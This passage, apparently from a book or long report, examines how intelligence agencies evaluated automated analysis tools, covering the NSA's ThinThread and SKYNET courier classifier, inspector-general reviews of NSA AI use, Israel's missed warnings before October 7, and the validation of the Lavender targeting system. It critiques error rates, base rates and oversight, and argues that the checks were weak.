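Hayden gave his fullest defense in his memoir, *Playing to the Edge* (2016). He wrote that parts of ThinThread were elegant, but that the technical expert he trusted most had told him it would not scale to the volume of modern communications. The NSA had also tried a prototype at a collection site in Yakima, Washington. According to Hayden, staff there spent months training it on a single target, but it still did little better than a human analyst, raised too many false alarms, and needed a lot of human help.

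This objection is serious because a prototype can look good at one site and be useless at others. As with the shipping containers, software with the same error rates produces more false alarms per true find where its targets are rarer. An agency that pilots software at a promising site will therefore tend to overestimate how well it will work elsewhere.

But Hayden didn't give a false alarm rate, and how many false alarms are "too many" depends on how many important messages the software found and how many analysts were available. The testers in March 2002 reported no technical barrier in the passages that are public, and their worry about growth was mainly about staffing. Hayden later conceded that industry was no better than the NSA at inventing things that didn't yet exist, which was much of what Trailblazer required.

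His second objection was legal. A 2009 draft history by the NSA's inspector general, which Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, describes an agency proposal, much like ThinThread's, to trace contacts through American phone numbers while hiding the numbers from analysts. In December 1999 Justice Department lawyers replied that this would still count as electronic surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which generally requires a court order. ThinThread's developers thought encryption protected Americans because no analyst could see a name without a warrant, but the lawyers objected to the analysis itself.

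Hayden, not the developers, would have had to answer for an unlawful program, which helps explain why he was more cautious than they were. In Joseph and Poznansky's model, too, the manager who approves deployment takes most of the blame for it. The legal objection lasted only until October 2001, when President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect and analyze Americans' communications without court orders. After that, the case against ThinThread rested mainly on doubts about whether it worked at scale.

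Nobody is known to have compared Trailblazer and ThinThread by running both on the same traffic. The NSA could have recorded a week of messages from several sites, had analysts label a large random sample, and compared how many important messages each system found and how much harmless traffic it flagged. It could then have repeated the test with ten times the volume. The audit has an appendix that reviews the capabilities of several systems, describes an "optimal system" and proposes an arrangement that might do better on both complexity and cost. This appendix may be the closest thing to a direct comparison, but the released version omits almost all of it.

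The people who have spoken publicly can't settle which program was better, because the developers had spent years on ThinThread and Hayden had staked his plans for the agency on Trailblazer. Hayden probably chose badly, since Trailblazer failed, but its failure doesn't show that ThinThread would have succeeded.

### Later reviews of AI at the NSA

The NSA now uses AI for tasks such as identifying speakers and processing human language, and it also judges the cyber skills of commercial AI models. Inspectors general have reviewed the agency's own use of AI at least twice since Trailblazer. For the first review, the Defense Department and NSA inspectors general ended an evaluation begun a year earlier and started again together, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Announcement of the Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency Integration* (2021). They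 finished in October 2022, and the department's page for the office's report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), lists it as classified.

According to a short summary published by the NSA Office of the Inspector General, evaluators found that the NSA had taken steps to bring AI into its signals intelligence work, but they wanted it to improve its inventory of AI capabilities and its requirements for documenting AI tools. They made two recommendations to the agency and one to the Defense Department. Twenty years earlier, ThinThread's testers had also complained about missing documentation. The inventory may be the bigger problem, because an agency can't be sure it has tested all its AI tools without a complete list of them.

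Congress ordered the second review. It asked the NSA Office of the Inspector General whether the agency was developing and adopting AI in a timely manner, whether it was following the relevant law and policy, and what was holding back "accelerated adoption". Two of these three questions are about speed. The office summarized its findings by saying that the NSA's AI governance was "still evolving" and that the agency could strengthen oversight. The NSA accepted all the recommendations, and the inspector general reported no interference.

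Neither summary gives an error rate for any system or indicates whether anyone had measured one. The American Civil Liberties Union requested the joint evaluation and other records in March 2024. It sued the following month because the agencies had released nothing, according to its complaint (ACLU, 2024). Mealey's *Parties* (2025) reported that in June 2025 the parties to that suit and a similar one were still negotiating over the requests or waiting for agencies to finish producing records. The public knows much more about SKYNET, an NSA program for finding terrorist couriers, because someone leaked slides about it.

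## The NSA's SKYNET courier classifier

American intelligence found Osama bin Laden in 2011 partly because the CIA had tracked a courier through mobile phone calling patterns. By 2012 an NSA research team was trying to find more al-Qaeda couriers with machine learning. Its work is known from *SKYNET* (2012), a set of 20 Top Secret slides dated June 5. Edward Snowden leaked the slides, and The Intercept (2015) published them. They include the error rates, so outsiders can check the team's reasoning, which they can't do for ThinThread.

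### Finding strangers with a courier's habits

The team had phone details for a few people it believed carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, and it wanted to find others who used their phones in the same way. It chose not to trace who had called the suspected couriers, which is a common way to extend a list of suspects. That made sense because two careful couriers might never call each other.

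The records came from major Pakistani phone companies, according to a companion presentation published as The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). They were metadata, which record who called whom, when and from where, but not what was said. The team scored about 55 million "selectors", the NSA's word for identifiers such as phone numbers. These were all the selectors seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They are called phones here, but someone with two SIM cards could count twice.

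The team reduced each phone's records to 80 features describing its owner's routine, contacts and travel. One was the number of different cell towers the phone had used, because the couriers traveled more than most Pakistanis. The public slides don't list all 80. The companion presentation mentions phones that only received calls, frequent changes of handset or SIM card, overnight trips and visits to airports. Analysts also wanted to know who had traveled from Peshawar to Lahore or Faisalabad and back in the past month.

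The team first tried a simple method called a centroid, which averaged the known couriers' features and ranked every other phone by how close it came to that average. It then tried a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each sort phones with a series of yes-or-no questions. In a hypothetical tree, the first question might be whether a phone used more than 40 towers in a week, and the next whether it made fewer than two calls a day. The computer chooses the questions that best separate the couriers from everyone else in the training data. It builds each tree from a different random sample of the data and considers only a few random features at each step, so the trees make different mistakes. A phone's score is the share of trees that class it as a courier's. A forest can detect combinations of habits, such as traveling constantly but rarely calling anyone, even when each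 habit is common by itself.

### A test with seven couriers

The team had only seven courier phones, each identified by a phone number and a SIM card code. It set aside each phone in turn, trained the random forest to tell the other six from 100,000 phones drawn at random, and then checked how highly the phone it had set aside scored. This is leave-one-out cross-validation, a standard way to test a classifier when examples are scarce.

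The team assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier. This was reasonable, because even if Pakistan had 100 courier phones, the random sample would have had only about a one-in-six chance of including any of them.

The slides give these results:

| Training data | Method | Features | False alarm rate at 50% miss rate | Mean reciprocal rank | Tasked phones in top 500 | Tasked phones in top 100 |
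|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random guessing | None | 50% | 1/23,000 (simulated) | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Known couriers | Centroid | All | 20% | 1/18,000 | – | – |
| Known couriers | Centroid | Outgoing | 43% | 1/27,000 | – | – |
| Known couriers | Random forest | Outgoing | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Known couriers plus phones from NSA reports | Random forest | Outgoing | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

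The team calculated the false alarm rates and reciprocal ranks on 100,000 test phones, and the figures in the last two columns on all 55 million. "Tasked" phones are ones the NSA had already selected for surveillance. "Outgoing" means the classifier used only features of outgoing activity.

The centroid performed poorly, and with outgoing features it was barely better than guessing. It had looked much better in early experiments, where one threshold gave miss and false alarm rates that were both between 10 and 20 percent. Its performance fell when the team compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence partners. The team deserves credit for making the test harder and reporting the worse result.

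The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by each courier's rank, so one or two high ranks can dominate it. The score of 1/9.9 therefore doesn't mean that couriers typically came about tenth. If one courier came second, another fifth and the other five far down the list, the result would be about 1/10. The false alarm rate suggests that the middle courier ranked around 180th out of 100,000.

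To get more training data, the team searched the NSA's intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these phones cut the false alarm rate from 0.18 to 0.008 percent. But the slides don't indicate that anyone confirmed the phones belonged to couriers, and the team had picked them partly because they already fitted the pattern it was looking for.

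### How many phones would it flag?

A false alarm rate of 0.18 percent sounds low, but

0.0018 × 55,000,000 = 99,000.

The forest would wrongly flag about 99,000 phones at a threshold that still missed half the couriers. At the lower rate,

0.00008 × 55,000,000 = 4,400.

Precision depends on how many couriers there were, which nobody knew. Suppose that either 100 or 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers, and the forest found half of them:

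| False alarm rate | Phones wrongly flagged | Precision with 100 courier phones | Precision with 1,000 courier phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 1 in 1,981 | 1 in 199 |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 1 in 89 | 1 in 10 |

For even half the flagged phones to belong to couriers at the lower rate, Pakistan would have needed about 8,800 courier phones.

The security expert Bruce Schneier used this kind of arithmetic in *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy* to argue that tests for very rare events, such as airplane terrorism, are useless. He was discussing an American screening program. "Useless" seems too strong for SKYNET. With 100 courier phones in the country, an analyst who picked phones at random would find one courier phone in every 550,000. One in 89 would be a huge improvement for an analyst who only wants to know where to look next, but a terrible basis for arresting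 or killing anyone.

The rates are also very uncertain. In a test with 100,000 phones, 0.008 percent is eight phones, so from sampling error alone, the true number of false alarms across Pakistan could easily be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. The miss rate is even less certain, because the test included only seven couriers. The classifier can't have missed exactly half of them, but if it missed four, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from 18 to 90 percent. That interval also assumes that the seven were a random sample of all couriers, but they were the ones the NSA knew about.

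There is no evidence that the NSA ever put 99,000 people on a list, though news stories repeated that figure. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* reported that the higher error rate could mean mislabeling about that many people. The team ranked all 55 million phones and looked at the top 500. A list that short would contain far fewer false alarms but would probably miss well over half the couriers.

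### One phone and a sevenfold improvement

The team described the forest trained on known couriers as a "7x improvement over random performance". That figure is based on a single phone, the only one of the forest's 100 highest-scoring phones that was already tasked. A random list of 100 would contain 0.13 tasked phones on average, and one is between seven and eight times that. But about 12 percent of random lists would include at least one tasked phone. If the forest had ranked its one tasked phone 101st, the same calculation would have shown zero improvement.

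The results for the top 500 are much stronger. The same forest had five tasked phones there, which would happen by chance only about once in 1,900 lists. Chance also can't explain the results of the forest with the extra training data, which had 21 tasked phones in its top 500 and six in its top 100. The team called the top-100 result a 46-fold improvement.

These figures don't measure success at finding couriers, though, because the NSA tasks phones for many reasons. The part of the list that The Intercept described included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, officers of Pakistan's own spy agency, and someone identified only as "Sikh Extremist". If the team calculated its chance figure over the same 55 million phones, about 70,000 of them were already tasked, far more than the number of couriers al-Qaeda's leaders could have had.

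The 46-fold figure may also be partly circular. The extra training phones came from the NSA's own reports, so the agency was probably already monitoring many of them. If the team left these phones in the list it scored, they would have ranked near the top and counted as successes. The slides don't show whether the team removed them. The team seems to have removed the seven known couriers, because otherwise the first forest would probably have had more than one tasked phone in its top 100.

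Random phones are a weak comparison because most Pakistanis don't regularly travel between Peshawar and Lahore. The team could have compared the classifier with a simple rule, such as listing everyone who often made that trip and rarely called anyone. It could also have had analysts investigate a random sample of the 479 untasked phones in the top 500. Instead, the team took the tasked phones as a sign that it was "on the right track" and presented many of the untasked ones as discoveries, so hardly any list could have counted against the classifier.

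### The journalist near the top of the list

The highest-scoring phone among those that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden several times, received his taped messages for broadcast, and made a 2011 documentary about bin Laden's years in Pakistan and Afghanistan. A reporter covering that subject visits the same cities as a courier and may well speak to some of the same people. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ 2015) objected that the NSA was treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism.

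The slides presented Zaidan as a success. They showed his photograph and terrorist watch-list number, and labeled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who worked for Al Jazeera. The watch-list number suggests that the government already had a file on him, so SKYNET probably didn't create the accusation. But the team used the accusation to support its classifier, and the slides contain no evidence for it. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, called him first class. The NSA declined to explain the label.

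Even if Zaidan had belonged to al-Qaeda, nothing on the slide suggests that he was a courier, which is what the classifier was supposed to find. Watching him might still have been useful, because he could have led the NSA to real couriers. Bin Laden worried in a 2010 letter that someone might track Zaidan to a meeting. But that would not make him a courier, and a skeptical team would have taken the result as a warning and checked how many other journalists, aid workers and traders were in the top 500.

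Zaidan suspected discrimination. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he asked why meeting bin Laden made him a suspect when nobody minded Western reporters doing it. The study's design gives him some support, because the team scored only phones that had never left Pakistan or Afghanistan. A visiting American reporter who carried a phone from home would probably not have been in the data.

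### Patrick Ball's criticism

In 2016 the news site Ars Technica asked Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, to look at the slides. Ball said there were very few known terrorists with which to train and test the model. He added that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its assessment was "completely bullshit". Nextgov took this to mean that the NSA had not tested SKYNET on new data.

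The claim that the NSA tested its classifier on its own training data is wrong for the couriers, at least in the most obvious sense, because the team scored each courier phone with a forest that had not trained on it. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* printed Ball's conditional remark but also correctly described how the NSA trained on six patterns and looked for the seventh.

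Ball's condition could still apply in less obvious ways. The team held out individual phones, but one courier may have used two of the seven. In that case, the forest would have learned his habits from one phone before it was tested on the other. The slides also don't show whether the 100,000 random phones used for testing were different from the 100,000 used for training. If they were the same, the forest had already learned that those phones were harmless, and the actual false alarm rate could be much higher than 0.18 or 0.008 percent.

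Ball gave SC Magazine a more measured assessment. He called random forests a good algorithm but thought the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. This criticism holds regardless of the answer to the question about the random phones. All seven couriers were linked to al-Qaeda's senior leadership, and some may have traveled the same routes. A forest trained on six of them could recognize the seventh and still miss a courier for another group in another part of the country.

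### Did the scores lead to strikes?

Jim Treinen, of the security company ProtectWise, shared Ball's concern about the small training set but doubted that the software made decisions by itself. He told SC Magazine that human analysts probably had the final word, "or at least I would hope so". The companion presentation partly supports him, since it includes a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritizes the travel reports.

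Nothing published shows that anyone ordered a strike because of a SKYNET score. There was reason to worry that this could happen, because the former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and other leaked documents show that phone tracking helped to identify drone targets. But this evidence is about metadata in general, which can include following the phone of someone already identified in other ways. Nobody has published an account of SKYNET's use comparable to those of Lavender, the Israeli military's system for marking suspected militants.

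Zaidan sued the government in 2017 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Zaidan v. Trump*), arguing that SKYNET had put him on a list of people the government could kill. The government said he couldn't rely on an allegedly classified document, even one that was on the internet. The judge rejected that argument but dismissed his claim, calling the link between SKYNET and a kill list "mere speculation" and noting that he hadn't alleged a strike on anyone else SKYNET had identified. She was deciding whether he had alleged enough to sue, before the government had to produce any evidence, so her ruling doesn't show that no link existed.

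The judge let the case of another plaintiff, Bilal Abdul Kareem, go ahead. Kareem, an American journalist, had survived five bombings in Syria in three months. Techdirt reported that the judge later ended his suit too, because the government invoked the state secrets privilege. An appeals court then found that he lacked standing (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*). Neither suit made the government reveal how it used SKYNET's scores.

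### What an outside statistician would have caught

The team was open about several weaknesses. They headed one slide with a claim of very low false alarm rates, but added "if we're allowed to miss half of them". On the last slide, they called their results preliminary and said the number of tasked phones was "hopefully indicative" of good performance outside the test. MacKenzie would expect this caution from people who produce test results. The slides don't show how confident the team's managers were.

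An outside statistician would probably have begun by multiplying the false alarm rates by 55 million. The slides include neither that calculation nor margins of error. Adding them would require no secret information beyond what is already on the slides.

The evaluation also has less obvious problems. The team compared at least six versions of its classifier, four centroids and two forests, on the same seven couriers. The best score in such a comparison is usually due partly to luck, so it tends to overstate how well that version works. The usual remedy is to hold back some cases for a final test, but a team with seven couriers can hardly spare any. The last slide also lists the 0.008 percent false alarm rate alongside a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10, but the two figures come from different forests. The extra training data that lowered the false alarm rate also worsened the reciprocal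 rank to 1/14.

The NSA had access to outside experts, and the companion presentation names Harvard and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as partners in the wider program. *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events* (Aftergood, 2009) reports that three years earlier JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, had warned it that nobody can validate a model of rare events that have never occurred. That warning concerned attacks on the scale of September 11 and applies only partly to couriers, who did exist and whom the NSA could sometimes identify. Inside Defense's *Known Unknowns* reports that the panel also rejected calls to suspend normal scientific testing so that urgent models could enter service quickly. This advice fits SKYNET better. The NSA could have frozen the forest in June 2012, waited until it had identified more couriers by other means, and then checked where their phones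 had ranked, but no public document shows whether it did.

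## Israel's Unit 8200, Lavender and the warnings before October 7

Israeli military intelligence used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. In October 2023, according to officers who spoke to a journalist, it investigated a random sample of the people Lavender had marked. SKYNET's team never did this for the strangers its classifier ranked highest. About two weeks before the Lavender check, on October 7, Hamas-led fighters crossed the Gaza border, killed about 1,200 people and abducted about 240. An Israeli analyst had been warning for months that Hamas was training for such an attack.

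### Unit 8200 and the "human bottleneck"

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate, much as the NSA does for the United States. *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection* (Siman-Tov, 2022) described the unit as leading the Israeli military's shift to machine learning. Yossi Sariel, who commanded the unit on October 7, had argued for that shift in *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book he published as "Brigadier General Y.S." In 2024, the Guardian reporters Davies and McKernan identified him as the author in *Identity of IDF intelligence chief is revealed by his e-book's digital trail*, after tracing the book to a private Google account in his name.

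Sariel thought people were too slow at finding and approving new targets, which he called a "human bottleneck". He proposed a "target machine" that would score people on hundreds or thousands of features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. People would still decide whether to attack, so the machine could not remove the whole bottleneck unless they spent less time approving targets.

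Abraham (2024) reports in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, that the book's guide to building such a machine closely resembles Lavender. Abraham also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science center, who said a system had found Hamas missile squad commanders in May 2021 by their likeness to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and chose the threshold, and that "people of flesh and blood" made the decisions.

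### An office whose job was to disagree

Military Intelligence also had a devil's advocate unit to criticize its own assessments. The military created it on the recommendation of the Agranat Commission, which investigated how Egypt and Syria had surprised Israel in October 1973. Israelis call the unit Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely".

The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit can take a dissenting view directly to the most senior decision makers. In the three weeks before October 7 he warned four times that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings were letters to all the senior decision makers in the army and the government. But he warned of a confrontation, which is less specific than an invasion. Israel had already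 fought several rounds with armed groups in Gaza, mostly over rockets, and a reader could have expected another one.

The devil's advocate office could write to anyone but had no power to make them act. It also belonged to the directorate it criticized, so it was not strictly an independent evaluator. A less obvious weakness is that readers know a devil's advocate is expected to object. A letter from the office is weak evidence of a threat if the office would have sent much the same one in a quiet month, just as reports of blood drives were weak evidence when KGB officers had been told to file them.

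Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the office sends such a letter in 80 percent of months that precede a war and 20 percent of quiet months. A letter would then multiply the estimated odds of war by four, so a reader who had put the chance at 0.5 percent should raise it to about 2 percent. A general who read the letter could correctly have still thought war unlikely, but he should have acted, because a 2 percent chance of an invasion justifies sending a few more companies to the border.

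Nobody has published a count of the office's earlier warnings, so outsiders can't judge how much weight these four deserved. The Cipher Brief's *One year later lessons from Israel's October 7 intelligence failures* concludes that Israeli intelligence had no effective process for questioning its assumptions.

In the weeks before the attack, the army's Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza front, also set up red teams to re-examine the belief that Hamas was deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement. At the end of September they largely agreed with that belief, according to ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, a 2026 account of evidence given to a military review. Their next deadline was in November, after the attack. Any commander who followed both efforts could therefore find an official skeptic who supported the view he already held.

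### The analyst's emails

A more specific warning came from lower in the ranks. In 2018 Israeli intelligence found a Hamas plan to overrun bases and communities near Gaza. It obtained a more detailed version in May 2022 and named the plan Jericho Wall. On July 6, 2023, a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, known in the press only by an initial, sent colleagues an email titled "Death in the Kibbutz at all Costs".

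The Jerusalem Post reported that she described a long exercise in late May by two companies of Nukhba fighters, Hamas's elite force. They had practiced with jeeps and motorcycles and rehearsed shooting down aircraft while senior Hamas members watched. The fighters had even used the Quran quotation at the top of the Jericho Wall document. She based her warning on this drill and the written plan it matched.

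Some of her colleagues were persuaded. One replied, "I am totally shocked right now," according to Israel National News, and staff at the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, called the drill another step toward Jericho Wall. Another colleague reminded the group that a scenario on the southern front had also seemed imaginary in 1973.

The division's intelligence officer called her warning a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. The October 2026 article names him as Lt. Col. Aryeh Amidror. In late September she saw more unusual activity and contacted the division again. Amidror thought a raid unlikely and put off the discussion until after Sukkot, a week-long Jewish holiday. Hamas attacked on the festival that ends the holiday. The military has since released Amidror from service.

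### Why the warnings changed so little

Most senior officers who discussed Jericho Wall thought it was a guide to building up Hamas's forces rather than a plan Hamas would soon carry out. The General Staff worried more about Hamas's 15,000 or so rockets and assigned most of its intelligence resources to them. Commanders also trusted the new border barrier and stationed fewer troops behind it. About 5,000 people attacked on October 7. Southern Command's worst case had been an attack by about 70 people from two places, according to Zitun in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, or by several dozen people at six to eight crossing points, according to the ynetnews account.

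Important information also failed to reach senior officers. Everyone in the July email exchange worked for Unit 8200 or the Gaza Division, and it isn't clear whether anyone passed the emails up the chain of command. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, learned of Jericho Wall only after the war began, although he had earlier led Military Intelligence and Southern Command. Some senior officers who reviewed the plan in the year before the attack did not know that its core dated from 2018. People familiar with the review's discussions think Southern Command might have asked for more troops if its commanders had known. The public accounts don't show whether compartmentalization kept this from the officers or nobody thought to tell them. What Vaughan calls structural secrecy could leave officers uninformed even without formal restrictions.

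This only partly supports the prediction that decision-makers will not have seen the evidence. The devil's advocate wrote to all of them, and ynetnews reported that the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, heard of the plan in 2018. In July 2022 the head of the Operations Division ordered preparations for a war based on Jericho Wall, but no action followed.

Southern Command also had a formal warning aid, a list of anomalies that together were supposed to reveal Hamas's intentions. On the night before the attack, dozens of Israeli SIM cards became active in phones in Gaza, and one intelligence officer immediately consulted the list from his home near the border, according to Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024). Officials received at least five warning signs that night and explained them away.

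Investigators later learned that Hamas had come close to launching the plan at least twice, around the spring holidays in 2022 and 2023. Those two occasions were something close to true cases, which the KGB had lacked, and would have been the best available test of the list. Israeli intelligence didn't know about them at the time.

### The military's inquiries

One of the military's own investigations, released in February 2025, concluded that nobody, "not even at the lowest intelligence level", had seen the attack coming. The analyst's emails contradict this, unless the investigators meant that nobody had predicted the exact date. *The October 7 Attack* (Wyss, 2024) had already included the lack of prior warnings in its list of early claims that turned out to be doubtful or false. The investigators also found "no systematic effort" to challenge the prevailing view of Hamas, even though the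 intelligence directorate had a permanent office for doing so.

An obvious weakness of these investigations was that Halevi summed them up himself and nobody had the job of investigating him, as Israel Hayom's *The verdict is clear the IDF failed* (2025) pointed out. The same newspaper had reported concern in 2024 that Unit 8200's commander, Sariel, was running an internal inquiry, against Halevi's orders, that could shape the unit's version of events. Sariel resigned that September, writing in his statement that the detailed information his unit had collected and distributed "failed to shatter the basic intelligence and military assumptions".

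Halevi's successor, Eyal Zamir, had a panel of former senior officers, led by the retired general Sami Turgeman, check the military's inquiries. The panel surveyed 25 inquiries and interviewed 80 officials, according to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. In November 2025 it reported that the surprise had not come from a lack of information and that direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". It found many of the inquiries inadequate. The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel* reported that nobody had investigated the handling of Jericho Wall. Zamir dismissed several senior officers, reprimanded others and gave the Jericho Wall question to a new team under another retired general, Roni Numa.

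Witnesses told Numa's team that only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers in Military Intelligence had insisted Hamas could carry out the plan. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph considers this worse than 1973, when many people in the directorate gave warnings and its chief ignored them. He told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that most of the directorate was wrong in 2023, and called this "intolerable conformity". Such conformity limits a devil's advocate, who can speak for a suppressed minority but has little to work with if almost everyone agrees.

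Retired generals reviewing their old army are more independent than a chief of staff reviewing himself, but not fully independent. Numa also may not examine politicians. Three years after the attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) cites critics of the government who said the delay made it more likely that evidence would be lost and testimony confused.

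### Did machines replace people who understood Hamas?

In July 2026 Numa said he was "very shocked" to find that serious people in the units believed speech-to-text software could replace the soldiers who listen to intercepted calls. They thought a machine could do the work of an Arabic specialist who "understands the culture", according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). Milshtein also lists trusting technology over cultural understanding among the causes of the failure.

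Numa criticized officers' reliance on the software, but he gave no error rate and did not identify a call that it had garbled or missed. Even accurate transcription can be harmful if it leads a unit to lose the people who can recognize a joke, a code word or a verse, while poor transcription may do little harm if specialists listen to the important calls again. Unit 8200 could test both the software's accuracy and the effect of relying on it by giving a month of recordings to Arabic specialists and only the transcripts to other analysts, then comparing what each group notices.

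The warnings weaken the case that technology blinded the unit. Unit 8200 collected the plan's details and saw the exercise, and one of its analysts understood what they meant. Officers overruled her, and there is no public account of them relying on a program that forecast quiet. It is plausible that heavy spending on sensors and software made them more confident that Hamas couldn't surprise them, but that is much harder to show.

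### How officers described Lavender

The evidence that AI displaced human judgment is stronger for the weeks after the attack. Abraham's account rests on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They said Lavender learned the features of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million people a score from 1 to 100, and those above a threshold became potential targets.

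At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and judged that it had marked 90 percent of them correctly. The army then approved its sweeping use.

The military rejected most of this account in a reply to +972 and in a longer statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024).

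| What the officers said | What the military answered |
|---|---|
| Lavender predicts who is a militant | The military uses no AI that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one; Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence |
| At its peak it marked 37,000 people for possible strikes | No such kill list exists, and the database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
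| After the sample check, staff treated its output almost as an order and did not have to look at the raw intelligence | An analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful |
| Review of a junior target took about 20 seconds, to make sure he was male | The same rule of independent verification applies |
| Officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians with each junior militant, whatever his importance | Commanders assess each strike individually, and legal policy did not change during the war |
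| The army systematically bombed marked men in their homes | There was no policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes |

The two accounts of verification could both be true, because the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. The military's claim about prediction is harder to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which a Unit 8200 officer described a system that rates people by their similarity to known militants. The military could mean that Lavender is a different program from the one in the lecture, or that a score isn't an identification until an analyst accepts it. In its statement to the Guardian, the military didn't mention the sample check or the threshold.

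Some later reports draw on the same accounts, so they add less confirmation than independent reports would. The Guardian received the officers' accounts from +972 before publication, as Fortune (2024) noted, and ynetnews took its description of the 90 percent check from the Guardian. Human Rights Watch separately assessed four Israeli digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defense institute, concludes that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems, but that the evidence suggests more concern with speed than with accuracy.

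### What a 90 percent check can establish

The officers called the figure accuracy, but their sample came only from people Lavender had marked, so it measures precision. If it held for the whole list, then

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

people on the list were not militants. That is the number wrongly marked, not the number killed, because nobody has published how many of those on the list the army attacked.

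The same 3,700 errors amount to a false alarm rate of about 0.16 percent across Gaza's population. SKYNET's first random forest had nearly the same rate but far lower precision, because couriers in Pakistan were much rarer than militants in Gaza.

The check had merits. People reviewed a random sample by hand, and the sample came from the system's actual output in the place where the army meant to use it. Sampling error is also a fairly small problem. If the sample was 300 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for precision runs from about 86 to 93 percent, which means between 2,600 and 5,200 errors on a list of 37,000.

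A larger problem is how the checkers defined a correct answer. According to Abraham, they checked for "affiliation with Hamas". Hamas governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants as well as fighters. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included employees of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defense workers in the training data. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a policeman marked by Lavender as a correct answer and missed the mistake in the training data. The public accounts don't show what definition or evidence the checkers used.

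The 90 percent figure also applies only to the threshold in force when the sample was drawn. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that a broader definition of an operative brought in police and civil defense staff. If the scores are informative, people with lower scores are less likely to be militants. Suppose Lavender was right about 90 percent of the first 20,000 people it marked and 70 percent of the next 17,000. It would have wrongly marked 7,100 people, nearly twice the 3,700 found by the usual method of taking 10 percent of all 37,000. Each change of threshold called for a new sample, but nobody has described one being drawn.

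B. said most of Lavender's mistakes came from targets who had given their phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. A checker could correctly confirm in October that a number belonged to a militant, but someone else might be carrying the phone by November. Checking a sample of marked people also can't measure the miss rate, the share of militants Lavender failed to mark.

### Twenty seconds

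The army used the result of the check to justify dropping most other checks. According to the officers, staff had once approved strikes on people at home only for senior operatives, and only after cross-checking the evidence at length. After October 7 the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, which expanded the list from dozens of people to tens of thousands. Before then, it had never authorized civilian deaths in strikes on junior militants. B. said the army allowed 15 civilian deaths per target in the first week, cut the limit to five, then raised it again when the lower limit made strikes difficult.

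The pressure for more targets was intense. "They really shouted at us," B. said. Another officer added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The organization relaxed its standards after a fairly good test, whereas Vaughan's work would predict that it would do so after a bad one. The public accounts mention no result that would have made it stop.

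The remaining review was a check that the target was male, usually by voice, because the military wings have no women. This would catch a phone that had passed to a wife but not one that had passed to a son or a brother. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day could have spent a full hour on every name in 37 days. That would have been slow by the army's standards in October 2023, but possible, and the analysts could have started with the men the army meant to attack first.

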